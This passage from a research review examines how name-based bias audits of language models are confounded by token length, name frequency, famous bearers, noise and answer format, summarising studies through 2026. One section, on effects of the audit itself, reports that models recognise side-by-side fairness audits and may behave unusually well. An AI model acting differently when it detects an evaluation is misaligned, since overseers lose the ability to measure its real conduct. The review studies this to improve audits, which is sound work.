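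| Two-token names | 78, 78, **0** | 78, 77.5, **0.5** |

In general, let *c* be the cost of the second token, *s*_W and *s*_B the shares of White and Black names that are one token, and *δ* the group effect. Then

raw gap = *c*(*s*_W − *s*_B) + *δ*.

The first term is the confound. It is zero if token length doesn't matter to the model (*c* = 0) or if the two lists have the same mix of token lengths. With BERT's shares from the table above, the difference *s*_W − *s*_B is 0.056 for men and 0.227 for women, so the same penalty per token would distort a comparison of women's names about four times as much as a comparison of men's names.

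Comparing names with the same number of tokens works perfectly here because the example is simple. If the group effect applied only to two-token Black names, an auditor who used only one-token names would find no effect, even though the raw gap would be 1.1 points. If the model penalised rare names rather than long ones, the comparison would remove the confound only to the extent that names with the same number of tokens were equally rare.

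As with class, explaining the gap doesn't remove the harm, since applicants with Black names in the first version of the example still lose 0.8 points more on average. But An and Rudinger note that if tokenization were the main cause of unequal treatment, that might suggest a technical remedy.

### Separating token length from group

An and Rudinger tried to separate the two influences in *Nichelle and Nancy*, using Social IQa, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. One question asks how to describe Kai, who made a wish and truly believed it would come true. The right answer is "a believing person", and one of the wrong ones is "a cynical person". Replacing Kai with Nancy should not change the answer.

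The study sorted names into 24 cells by race or ethnicity (four groups), gender (two) and token length in BERT (one, two or three). Each cell had 30 names, except that there were only 7 three-token Asian men's names and 19 three-token Asian women's names, which brought the total to 686. The study then fine-tuned (trained further) a BERT model on Social IQa and tested it on more than 4.8 million questions, made by generating many new wrong answers for 50 original questions.

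The measure is how often a wrong answer containing a particular word fools the model when the question contains a particular name:

SR(*w*, *n*) = P(the model picks the wrong answer | the answer contains *w* and the question contains *n*).

For Nichelle, 5,457 of the wrong answers contained the word "violent", and the model picked 183 of them, a success rate of 3.35% (the paper prints 3.28%, apparently by mistake). Repeating this for 736 words gives each name a success-rate vector of 736 numbers, a kind of profile of the mistakes the model makes about people with that name.

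If the model treated names alike, a name's profile would not show what kind of name it was. To test this, An and Rudinger took two cells, averaged three random profiles from each to get its centre, and assigned every profile to the nearer centre. Guessing would be right about half the time. They compared each result with 10,000 random regroupings of the same names.

The assignments were almost perfect for most pairs of cells. Among one-token women's names, the test separated Black from White names without error, so race mattered even when gender and token length were the same. The test also separated names of the same race and gender but different token length. But accuracy was lower, though still above 80%, for White men's and White women's one-token names, and the test could not distinguish one-token Asian men's names from one-token Asian women's names.

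So both the group and the token length have a detectable effect, at least in this model. But the test is a limited measure of bias, because it detects any consistent difference between profiles, including harmless ones, and doesn't show which group the model treats worse. Most accuracies were also close to 100%, so we can't tell from them whether race or token length matters more.

The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were in the same direction but weaker. An and Rudinger suggest that the different tokenization methods, training methods and training texts may be responsible. They also had fewer names, 608 in all, with only 12 one-token names for Black women and 8 for Hispanic women. The treatment of spaces may also have weakened the results. If they sorted names by the form without a space, as the split of "Nancy" suggests, some names they counted as two tokens would have been one token in the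 middle of a sentence.

They also tried to remove the differences. They copied the Social IQa training questions with new names, drawn evenly from all the groups and token lengths, until the training set was 16 times as large, and fine-tuned BERT on the result. The profiles remained about as easy to tell apart. This should have helped if the model had learned its associations mainly from the Social IQa questions, so they conclude that most of the bias comes from pretraining. They leave open whether changing the names in the pretraining text in the same way would work better.

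They separated frequency from the other features much less cleanly than they did token length. Their cells didn't include frequency, and they report only that the profiles clustered weakly by it. One-token names were more frequent on average than the rest, so comparing them with two-token names also compares common names with rarer ones. Two-token and three-token names had similar frequencies, so comparisons between them are less affected by this problem.

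### Frequency without token length

In *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models*, Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu (2023) tested GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa on Social IQa questions containing the 200 most frequent and the 200 least frequent names in American birth records. After fine-tuning, the models were about equally accurate with common and rare names, but their answers agreed slightly less across rare names than across common ones, a relative difference of 1 to 2% in all three models. Switching between men's and women's names had no significant effect on accuracy or agreement.

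This looks like a small effect of frequency, separate from gender. But Jeoung and colleagues didn't control for token length, and the rarest names in birth records must nearly all be several tokens long. Their experiment and *Nichelle and Nancy* therefore have opposite gaps, and neither shows whether a model would treat a rare name differently if it were a single token.

There may be no clean way to separate the effects of frequency and tokenization using ordinary names, because frequency determines which strings become single tokens. A researcher could retrain a model from scratch with a few rare names added to the vocabulary, but this would be expensive for any model of useful size.

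In earlier work, Wolfe and Caliskan studied models' internal representations of names instead of the models' answers. They took 1,000 Reddit comments that mentioned someone called Taylor and replaced Taylor with each name in their study. The representations of rare names varied less across comments than those of common names, with rank correlations from −0.52 to −0.76 between a name's frequency and the similarity of its representations across comments. They concluded that the models had overfitted rare names, tying them too closely to the few contexts in which they had occurred.

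Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported a programming error in the second measurement behind that argument, the comparison of a name's representation in later layers with its initial one. With the error fixed, this measurement no longer correlated significantly with frequency. The finding about sameness across contexts still stands, but it is weaker evidence of overfitting by itself.

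Wolfe and Caliskan also measured how closely each name's representation resembled those of pleasant and unpleasant words. In BERT, rarer minority names were closer to the unpleasant words when the lists had 25 words (a correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness), but the correlation fell to −0.02 with lists of 8 words. In GPT-2, it was close to zero with both list lengths.

The link between rarity and unpleasantness is more firmly established for word embeddings, an older technology that represents each word as a single fixed list of numbers. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) trained embeddings on 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas and measured how much closer White names were to pleasant words than Black names were in each area. This measure of bias correlated with residents'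 implicit racial bias (0.23). It also correlated with racial resentment in surveys, but in the wrong direction (−0.19), so the tweets seemed more biased where White residents expressed less resentment.

Name frequency explained why areas where few Black people live got high scores for bias. Black names are rare on Twitter in those areas. Positive words are more common than negative ones in most text, and embeddings tend to place common words near other common words, so rare names end up nearer to negative words regardless of what people say about those who have them. When van Loon and colleagues controlled for the relative frequency of Black names, the correlation between the scores and implicit bias fell to 0.06, and none of the five correlations they examined remained significant. The lack of significance among 214 areas doesn't prove that the tweets were unbiased, but it does mean that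 the measure added little information beyond how often the names appeared.

Psychologists had a similar dispute about people. In the Implicit Association Test, introduced in 1998, participants sort names and words by pressing keys, and many are faster when White names share a key with pleasant words. Critics objected that White participants know more people with White names, and that people tend to like what is familiar. Later experiments that controlled for familiarity still found a preference for White over Black, so familiarity does not seem to fully explain the effect in people. This result can't be carried over to models, because the reasons they treat common and rare words differently are not the same as in people.

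One of those reasons applies when the model has to produce the name, as in IOI. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) traces part of the effect of frequency in GPT-2 to fixed numbers that the model adds near the end of its computation. These numbers raise the probability of frequent words and lower that of rare ones, whatever the prompt. Removing them brought the model's predictions closer to an even spread over the vocabulary, though the effect was smaller in larger models. The paper studied words in general, but there is no reason to expect names to differ, so a common name probably starts with an advantage over a rare one before the model has used anything in the sentence.

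### Names with famous bearers

A name can also be frequent because of one person. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) gave GPT-2 XL sentence openings that ended in a first name and measured the probability of the next word. After "A new report from CNN says that Donald", the probability of "Trump" was 99%. This is reasonable because news reports often mention Donald Trump, but the probability was still 34% after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald". For "Clinton" after "Hillary", the two probabilities were 92% and 47%.

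How often a model completed the names of people in the news depended heavily on its training text. GPT-2, trained on web pages that included news, often did so, while its predecessor GPT, trained on fiction, seldom did.

A name's famous bearer also affected what models wrote about other people with that name. Shwartz and colleagues had each model continue "[name] is a" 50 times for each name, including Donald. They then removed the names from the continuations and trained a classifier to tell which of two names each continuation was written for. For GPT-2 XL, the classifier scored 0.97 for Bernie (1 is perfect), compared with an average of 0.55. Donald's continuations were also much more negative than average (0.55 compared with 0.33), although Alice's were the most negative of all (0.62), and no politician accounts for that. Virginia and Irma were also easy to recognise, probably because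 Virginia is a state and Irma was a hurricane.

Shwartz and colleagues also wrote 26 short reading questions about two people and checked how often a model's answer changed when the two names were swapped. A large RoBERTa model fine-tuned on a standard reading test changed its answer 9.8% of the time on average, but 34.6% of the time for Hillary and 19.6% for Emily, a name that audits have used for White applicants since 2004. A version fine-tuned on Winogrande, a set of puzzles about which of two people or things a sentence refers to, changed its answer only 2.5% of the time. With additional training on school reading exams, the rate fell to 0.2%. They suspect that Winogrande helped because it contains so many names that don't refer to anyone in particular.

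This result is more encouraging than the failed attempt with Social IQa, but the two are compatible. Training can evidently stop a model from mixing up its answers when two names in a puzzle are swapped, without removing subtler differences in the kinds of mistakes it makes about each name.

Famous bearers, like other associations peculiar to one name, are a problem mostly for audits that use few names. A name's frequency in the population is a poor guide to whether it has this problem. Donald and Hillary both do, but in the 1990 US census Donald ranked 15th among men's names and Hillary 788th among women's.

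### Current models

BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 date from 2018 or 2019, and few tests separate these features in recent models. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) shows that newer models are still sensitive to word frequency when they judge whether one statement follows from another, though its test was not about names. The models tend to be right when word frequencies point to the correct answer, and make more mistakes when the frequencies point the other way.

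Nayeem and Rafiei ran the most direct test on names. They formed 200 pairs, each with one name that was a single token in three current model families (Qwen, Llama and Ministral) and one that was two or three tokens in all of them. The names in a pair belonged to the same racial and gender group and were similar in length and in how many Florida voters had them. They used half the pairs to set up the measurement and the other half to test it.

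Each prompt described an applicant or patient and ended with "In one adjective, [name] seems". The score is a weighted sum of the model's probabilities for a short list of adjectives, with weights such as +2.92 for "competent" and −3.13 for "lacking". It was calculated at a middle layer and again at the final output. In the table, a positive number means a higher score for the one-token name.

| What the adjectives describe | Gap at a middle layer | Gap at the output |
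|---|---|---|
| Promise of a fellowship applicant | 0.131 | −0.027 |
| Competence of a job applicant | 0.072 | −0.100 |
| Concern about a patient | 0.059 | −0.213 |
| Trustworthiness of a borrower | 0.051 | 0.081 |

Nayeem and Rafiei emphasise their middle-layer results, which depend heavily on one model. For the fellowship applicant, the gap was 0.366 in Qwen, 0.026 in Llama and 0.001 in Ministral. An auditor would be more interested in the output, where the gap for job applicants was reversed and names of two or three tokens got slightly more favourable adjectives. When Nayeem and Rafiei extended the test to eight models, seven showed this reversed gap and the other, Phi-4, showed no clear difference.

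If that pattern holds for real hiring decisions, *c* in the invented example above should be negative, because a second token would raise the score instead of lowering it. Since Black names are more often split, token length would then hide bias against them instead of imitating it. With *c* = −1, the same shares of one-token names and a true group effect of 0.5 points, the raw gap would be only 0.1 points, small enough that an auditor might well declare the model fair.

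It is also uncertain whether token length itself is responsible. Nayeem and Rafiei say that they could not observe how often each name occurred in the training text, and they don't claim to have isolated a causal effect. Tokenizer vocabularies are based on text frequencies, so a one-token name and a two-token name with equally many bearers in Florida probably did not occur equally often in training. In another experiment, they pushed the models' internal values for the names towards or away from "competent", which shifted the models' later choices between two candidates. This shows that the models use such information, but the experiment could be done with any name, whatever its token length, so it doesn't establish that token length is responsible.

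The size of the effect can also differ between models that share a tokenizer. Nayeem and Rafiei compared versions of Qwen before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Both versions use the same tokenizer, but the middle-layer gap for concern about a patient was 1.54 before and −0.06 after. They chose the layer separately for each version, which may account for part of the change. An auditor therefore has to measure the effect of an extra token for each model and task, rather than estimate it once and subtract it from every later audit. Nayeem and Rafiei could examine only the tokenizers of the largest commercial models, so they couldn't measure the effect in those models.

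## What do name audits of current models find?

The first audits of language models, mostly on models from 2023 and 2024, gave conflicting results about which groups the models favoured. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) cites two that found advantages for women and minorities and three, including *Computer says 'no'*, that found penalties for minority applicants. In all five, the model judged one application at a time. In a sixth, models favoured some groups when choosing between candidates but penalised the same groups when setting salaries. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) describes another audit, in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men.

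These audits used different models, names and prompts and measured different outcomes, so comparing them can't show why their results differ. Audits from 2026 make the cause easier to identify by giving many models the same test, or one set of models several tests.

### A change of sign between generations

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* gave fourteen models the same paired test. Each model read a real job posting and one candidate's profile, then answered "yes" or "no" to offering the candidate a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively White. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the total, shown as the gap in the first row below. A positive gap means the model favoured White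 names or men.

| Model | Released | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (unclear) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (unclear) | +0.11 (unclear) |
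| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

("Unclear" means that the 95% confidence interval includes zero.)

The other seven models fit the same pattern. None of the thirteen models from 2024 or later clearly favoured men or White names. The paper suggests that developers' later rounds of training have pushed models away from the biases in their training text, and that this push initially went too far.

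The later models agree reasonably well, but the change of sign depends on a single older model, which was unusual in accepting 91% of applicants. The paper also reports that race and gender gaps are correlated across models, which would fit a common cause in training. The correlation in its published figures is about 0.3, and roughly zero without GPT-3.5-turbo.

It is also unclear how many of the changed answers had anything to do with names. GPT-oss-120b gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs, almost 12% of the total, but these split nearly evenly (1,382 for the White candidate and 1,421 for the Black one). The audit ran each prompt once at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most probable next token, and treated the answers as fixed, though in practice they may vary. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) happened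 to send four models pairs of identical prompts at temperature 0, and the two scores differed 17% of the time. Such random changes should affect both groups equally, so they can't easily explain a gap of 2 or 3 points. But they make a count of changed answers a poor measure of how sensitive a model is to names.

Token length is harder to dismiss, because the audit did not match its names by number of tokens. In Nayeem and Rafiei's adjective test, most of the recent models slightly favoured names with more tokens. If recent models also do this in interview decisions, some of the advantage for Black and female names could come from tokenization.

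### Three answer formats

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether audits reach different results because auditors ask the question in different ways. The idea came from FairFund-Bench, a 2026 benchmark on charitable aid. The models it tested favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some of these claimants when ranking appeals side by side.

To see whether the same happens elsewhere, Vohra and Ravikiran combined twelve nameless profiles each for hiring, lending and emergency triage with 40 full names, five for each gender in four groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian). Five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated single applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions on them, and ranked applications in sets of four. Including additional checks, the study used 40,726 requests.

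When four applications were identical apart from the names, the models always ranked them as a four-way tie, which is the sensible answer. They also tied every set in which the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence about race in particular. The informative rankings therefore used four applications of different quality. Across all the sets, names from each racial group appeared equally often on strong and weak applications and in each place on the list, so the averages were a fair comparison even though no single prompt was.

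Before collecting any data, Vohra and Ravikiran specified 36 comparisons, one for each combination of three domains, three formats and four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian names each against White names, and women's names against men's). At the usual 5% threshold, chance would make about two of the 36 look significant, so they corrected for the number of tests. None of the 36 differences was significant after the correction. They didn't find the reversal between rating and ranking either. In hiring, the contrast between Black and White names differed by only 0.01 standard deviations between the two formats, though the confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17.

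The models rated Black names 0.047 points higher than White names in hiring (interval 0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 points higher in lending (0.016 to 0.074). Vohra and Ravikiran report that these differences fell short of their corrected threshold, but acknowledge that one could also read them as a small, consistent advantage for Black names. When they let two of the models reason before answering, the hiring difference for those models fell from 0.075 to 0.009.

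### When "no difference" rules something out

A comparison can fail to reach significance because there is no effect or because the data are too noisy to show one. An equivalence test helps to tell these apart. The researcher picks a margin *m*, the size of difference worth ruling out, and then checks whether the estimate *d* and its standard error *s* satisfy

|*d*| + 1.645*s* < *m*.

If they do, the result is bounded: the data exclude a difference as large as *m* in either direction, with a 5% risk of error. Otherwise, the result is only null, and there may still be a difference of that size.

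Vohra and Ravikiran's first null result on hiring rankings did not rule out the effect they were looking for. They set the margin *m* at 0.067 places in the ranking, the largest ranking effect in FairFund-Bench. Their first 150 sets gave an estimate of 0.022 with a standard error of about 0.057, which put the left-hand side of the test at about 0.116, well above the margin. They then added 600 sets, which lowered the estimate to 0.008 and the standard error to 0.027. The left-hand side fell to 0.052, so the test succeeded. They say they decided to add the sets after seeing the first estimate.

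They did not extend the lending and triage rankings. The smallest effects those rankings could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, two to three times the margin, so "no significant difference" is much weaker evidence there than in hiring. The hiring ratings only narrowly passed their own equivalence test, with a bound of 0.084 points against a margin of 0.090. Both margins come from an earlier paper's results and don't show how large a difference would matter to an applicant.

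Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial disparities of known size in the data to check that their analysis could find them. In the triage rankings, it estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, one of 0.25 as 0.19, and one of 0.10 as 0.08, though the interval for the smallest included zero. The method would therefore have detected a large bias, but this check doesn't show that it could detect effects as small as the ones in dispute.

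### Effects of the audit itself

An application's position in the list affected its rank about as much as the group its name suggested. The application listed first gained 0.11 places (interval 0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest group difference in the same rankings was 0.049. The data don't establish that position matters more, because the interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero. But an auditor who always listed the White applicant first could easily mistake the advantage of being listed first for racial bias.

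Vohra and Ravikiran reported making a related mistake in a side experiment on the wording of the instructions. A small error in their schedule for assigning names put Black names on weaker applications. With one of the new wordings, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower, a false effect several times larger than any real one in the study. When the researchers compared scores for the same applications, the change due to wording was 0.01.

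A different worry is that models may recognise an audit and behave unusually well. To check, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its own earlier prompt in a new session and asked what the prompt was for. Given a list of options, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" for every set of identical applications with names from different groups. They also chose it for 74% of the mixed-quality sets in which all four names came from the same group and there was no demographic contrast to find. Evidently the option itself prompted the answer. When the models had to describe the purpose in their own words, the results were quite different:

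| What the prompt contained | Described as a fairness or bias test |
|---|---|
| Four identical applications, names from different groups | 89% |
| Four identical applications, different hobby or neighbourhood | 89% |
| Four applications of different quality, names from different groups | 2% |
| One application | 0% |

Models therefore seem to recognise audits mainly from seeing four identical applications together. This is a serious problem for the usual side-by-side audits, but much less so for audits like *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, which show one candidate at a time. A model's later comments on a prompt may not reflect what influenced its original answer.

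### Measuring the noise floor

A model that samples its words at random will sometimes change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. The rate of these changes is the noise floor, and a name swap has to change answers more often than this before the difference can be attributed to the name. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, measured this floor for every model they audited.

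In the first of two studies, Young and Matthews had four small models each read six short cases of acute pain, rate the pain from 0 to 10 and recommend a type of painkiller. The prompt either stated the patient's race and sex or gave only a name and age. Each combination of race and sex had two names, such as Greg Baker and Todd Walsh for White men. Young and Matthews compared the responses for each of the other identities with those for the White man in the same case.

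They also paired the runs by seed, a number that fixes the random draws a model makes as it chooses words. If two runs share a seed, less of the difference between their answers should be due to chance. The table gives the share of pairs in which the decision about a strong opioid changed when only names signalled identity.

| Model | Same prompt, different seed | Different identity, same seed | Different identity, different seed |
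|---|---|---|---|
| gemma3 12B | 8.3% | 7.6% | 11.8% |
| qwen3 14B | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| ministral-3 14B | 16.0% | 8.6% | 18.9% |
| llama3.2 3B | 11.0% | 2.9% | 9.2% |

The fair comparison is between the first and last columns of numbers, because both compare runs with different seeds. Those two columns are close for every model. The second column shows higher consistency with a changed patient than the first shows with an unchanged prompt, but this is because the runs in the second column share a seed.

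In the second study, Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With different seeds, changing the identity altered answers a median of only half a percentage point more often than rerunning the same prompt. Sharing a seed made no difference in about half the configurations that supported it, including all those with reasoning switched on, so it is useful but auditors cannot rely on it.

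Auditors can also go wrong by comparing the spread of scores across several groups with a noise floor from two runs. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), who made the profiles that Vohra and Ravikiran used, describe this error in *AgentFairBench*. Suppose names have no effect and a model's scores vary from run to run with standard deviation σ. Two scores for the same profile will differ by 1.13σ on average, but the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores, one for each group, will average 2.53σ because the range tends to widen with more draws. An auditor who divides the second figure by the first gets 2.25 and may conclude that the groups differ by more than twice the noise. Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an early draft, where they read a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity. Comparing six groups with six reruns avoids the error.

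With that corrected, they tested four models and found small differences between groups in the hiring scores of three. Of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt style, four showed a consistent ordering of the groups after correction for multiple tests. White men's names scored lowest in all four, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. Each group had only five names, so a few White men's names that happened to score low could explain this result.

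### Pain ratings and opioids

None of the 1,386 identity comparisons in Young and Matthews' second study remained significant after correction across the whole study. The strongest evidence comes from 50 cases written by a clinician. With only six cases, no result could be significant after correction for seven comparisons, however biased the model was. Their test considers every way of flipping the signs of the case averages, and six cases allow only 2⁶ = 64 ways, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 2/64, or 0.031.

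On the 50 cases, the largest difference in pain ratings between any identity and the White man was 0.17 points out of 10, and equivalence tests excluded a difference of half a point in all 238 comparisons. The opioid results are less conclusive. The tests excluded a difference of 10 percentage points in 229 of the 238 comparisons, but a difference of 5 points in only 170. Nine of the seventeen configurations also offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly have offered one more often to anyone else. In the first study, the data were compatible with differences of about 20 points, so its null result is weak evidence against a difference.

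A few comparisons remained statistically significant under a less strict correction within one configuration. All of them favoured Black patients and came from prompts that stated race outright.

Two incidental findings matter for other audits. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. An audit using such cases would find no bias in those models because they would be making no judgement. One model, gemma3, rated other patients' pain slightly higher than White men's, but the difference came almost entirely from Greg Baker. Other patients averaged 0.133 points above him but only 0.010 above Todd Walsh, another White man. Young and Matthews didn't test this formally, but an audit with Greg Baker as its only White man might have reported a bias against White men.

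The opioid dose varied far more by model than by patient. White men received the high dose in 6% of answers from one model and 93% from another.

### Higher salaries for men

The résumé study by Keita and colleagues seems to show the opposite. They gave five models 2,484 résumés in matched versions for men and women and asked for a salary estimate. Every model gave the men's versions higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. When the models were told to base their estimates "on the name only", the gap was usually larger, at 1.3% to 4.5%.

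The versions also differed in title (Mr. or Mrs./Ms.), pronouns and descriptions, with men more likely to be "decisive" and women "empathetic", so this is not the effect of a name alone. The name-only instruction left all of these differences in the prompt. It also practically invited the model to use the name, which is why Keita and colleagues treat it as a stress test.

They separated the cues in a smaller experiment with 300 résumés and four models. Each résumé appeared with a man's or a woman's header (name, title and pronouns) and with masculine or feminine descriptions, in all four combinations, so the full gap is the sum of a header effect and a description effect. When the prompt cast DeepSeek as an ordinary recruiter, a man's header added 1.47% and masculine descriptions added 1.03%, for a full gap of 2.50%. In the same role, the header added 1.33% for Llama and 1.19% for Mistral,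 but had no clear effect for GPT-4o-mini (−0.41%). When the prompt cast the model as a senior HR expert, only Llama showed a clear header effect (1.99%). Descriptions mattered for every model in both roles. The header effects don't isolate the name, because the header also includes a title and pronouns that state gender outright.

Keita and colleagues also show why a noise floor is useful for outcomes other than scores. In a small check with eight résumés, GPT-4o-mini's lists of recommended jobs for a man and a woman with the same résumé had an overlap of 0.527 (where 1 means identical), while two lists from the same prompt had an overlap of 0.517. Without the same-prompt comparison, the partial overlap between the man's and the woman's lists could be mistaken for unequal treatment.

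### How far the audits conflict

Both hiring studies tested GPT-4o-mini. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that it favoured women for interviews by 1.85 points, while Keita and colleagues found that it estimated higher salaries for men. The conflict mostly disappears when the descriptions are the same, since a man's header alone gave no clear advantage.

The results for DeepSeek still conflict. Its V3.1 model favoured women for interviews by 2.12 points, but in Keita and colleagues' experiment a man's header raised the salary estimate. Keita and colleagues may have used a different version, and estimating a salary is also a different task from recommending someone for an interview. A salary estimate partly reflects a labour market in which women earn less, so a model could predict lower pay for a woman and still recommend interviewing her. Keita and colleagues did not test this explanation.

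Hoffstedde and colleagues tested something closer to the interview decision by having five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, score 60 Japanese-style résumés for jobs in finance and healthcare. Résumés with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on a ten-point scale (interval 0.121 to 0.203), although Llama 3.3 70B showed no clear difference by itself. Telling the models to ignore name and gender did not significantly reduce the gap. So on suitability, recent models mostly rate women slightly higher or show no preference. The evidence that models favour men comes from salary estimates and from older models.

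The studies differ more in the size of the racial gap than in its direction. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, yes-or-no hiring decisions differed by only 0.2 points between Black and White names (interval −0.5 to 0.2), whereas several models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* favoured Black names by 1 to 3 points. One of these models, Qwen3.5-397B, was in both studies. The number of profiles may explain much of the difference. A small preference can change a yes-or-no decision only if the application is borderline, and twelve profiles may include few such cases, while thousands of varied pairs will include many. Realistic prompts may matter too, since Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates after adding realistic context.

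### What the names could still carry

None of these audits measured or matched the number of tokens in its names, and only one took account of frequency.

| Audit | Names for each race and gender | Matched on frequency? | Matched on token length? | What else could differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | Two published American lists | No | No | Class, age |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 full names | No | No | Class, how foreign the name seems |
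| Morla and colleagues | 5 full names | No | No | Class, familiarity |
| Young and Matthews, six cases | 2 full names | No | No | Class, age, quirks of one name |
| Young and Matthews, 50 cases | 10 first names | No | No | Class, age |
| Keita and colleagues | At least 670 full names | No | No | Class, title, pronouns |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | 12 first names, one surname | By rank | No, but adjusted for spoken length | Associations of the written characters |

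Hoffstedde and colleagues paired the most common suitable women's name with the most common suitable men's name, and so on down the list. The ranks come from names given to children between 2008 and 2022, so two names of equal rank may not be equally common in a model's training text. They also adjusted for the number of morae (the beats of spoken Japanese), because women's names tend to have fewer. The number of morae may not correspond to the number of tokens, which depends on how a tokenizer handles the written characters.

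Class is confounded with race in every American list here. When Morla and colleagues checked how their names come across, perceived class tracked perceived race. If models rate applicants lower for seeming poor, that penalty could hide part of a preference for Black names, or all of it where an audit found no gap.

Vohra and Ravikiran's data limit some of these possibilities. After they accounted for group, scores barely varied between names, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.004 on a scale where the noticeable effects were around 0.05. Leaving out any one name changed no main result by more than 0.02. Names within a group presumably differ in frequency, token length and perceived class, so if any of these strongly affected the five models, some names should have consistently done better than others. But five names per group is a small sample for this purpose, and the comparison can't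 detect the effect of a feature that all the names in a group share.

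## Do names give the same verdict as other signals of identity?

A name audit uses a name to represent a group, but people also reveal their group by how they write, what they talk about or what they say about themselves. If a model responds to the group itself, an audit should give similar results with any of these cues. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four of them on 14.8 million prompts in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*.

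They started from 501 questions in which a user asks whether to see a doctor, what starting salary to request, or whether something is illegal. By varying the wording, jobs and cities, they expanded these to 14,440 questions. The model had to answer yes or no, or name a salary, and the right answer never depended on race or gender. They then signalled the user's identity in four ways:

- **First name.** A line of stored "memory" before the question gave the user's name, such as Tyrone. The names came from three published lists, with 50 names per list for each combination of race (Black or White) and gender.
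- **Dialect.** They translated the question into African American Vernacular English (AAVE), so that "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss". A native speaker checked the translations.
- **Earlier conversation.** A real exchange between a chatbot and an American of known race and gender came before the question.
- **Explicit statement.** The memory line said, for example, that the user was a Black male.

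The models were Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, which are small open models, and GPT-5.2.

### Do the cues change the same answers?

For each question *i* and cue *c*, Tonneau and colleagues calculated a shift:

*d*ᵢ(*c*) = average answer with the cue − average answer with no cue.

For yes-or-no questions, the average is the share of "yes" answers. Each cue produces a list of shifts, one per question. Two lists have a correlation of 1 if both cues raise and lower the answers to the same questions in the same proportions. The figures below are averages across tasks and models.

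| Lists of shifts compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same race, two different name lists | 0.99 |
| Same race, two sources of conversations | 0.92 |
| Same race, names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
| Same race, conversations and other kinds of cue | about 0.7 |
| Same race, dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |
| Black and White, both signalled by names | 0.99 |
| Black and White, both signalled by explicit statements | 0.89 |

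The top row shows close agreement between lists that have few names in common. This doesn't establish that auditors can use the lists interchangeably, because the shifts for Black names match those for White names just as closely. Adding a memory line with a name changes the answers in much the same way whether the name is Tyrone or Greg, so the lists would agree equally well if the models ignored race altogether.

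Part of this agreement may come from how the shifts are calculated. Each shift for a question subtracts the same no-cue answer, and each question had only one no-cue version, which the open models answered three times and GPT-5.2 once. If a model happens to answer "no" where it would usually answer "yes", the shifts for every cue rise together. The name averages are much less noisy because they cover 100 names per race from each list, so two name lists could correlate at nearly 1 even if names had no effect.

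Dialect is different because it also had only one version per question, so its own noise lowers the correlation. If neither dialect nor names had any effect, their shifts would correlate at about 0.71 (1/√2). The observed average for dialect is well below that, so dialect probably changes different answers than names do.

These correlations don't measure bias either. If Black names lowered every salary by $1,000 more than White names did, the two lists of shifts would still correlate perfectly.

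### How often the verdict changes

Tonneau and colleagues measured bias by dividing the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, so a ratio of 1 means parity. For dialect, the White comparison was the original question in standard English. They tested three models on three tasks. In eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of gender. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, the ratios for race ran from 0.959 to 1.024, so Black users appeared to get fewer favourable answers with one cue and more with another.

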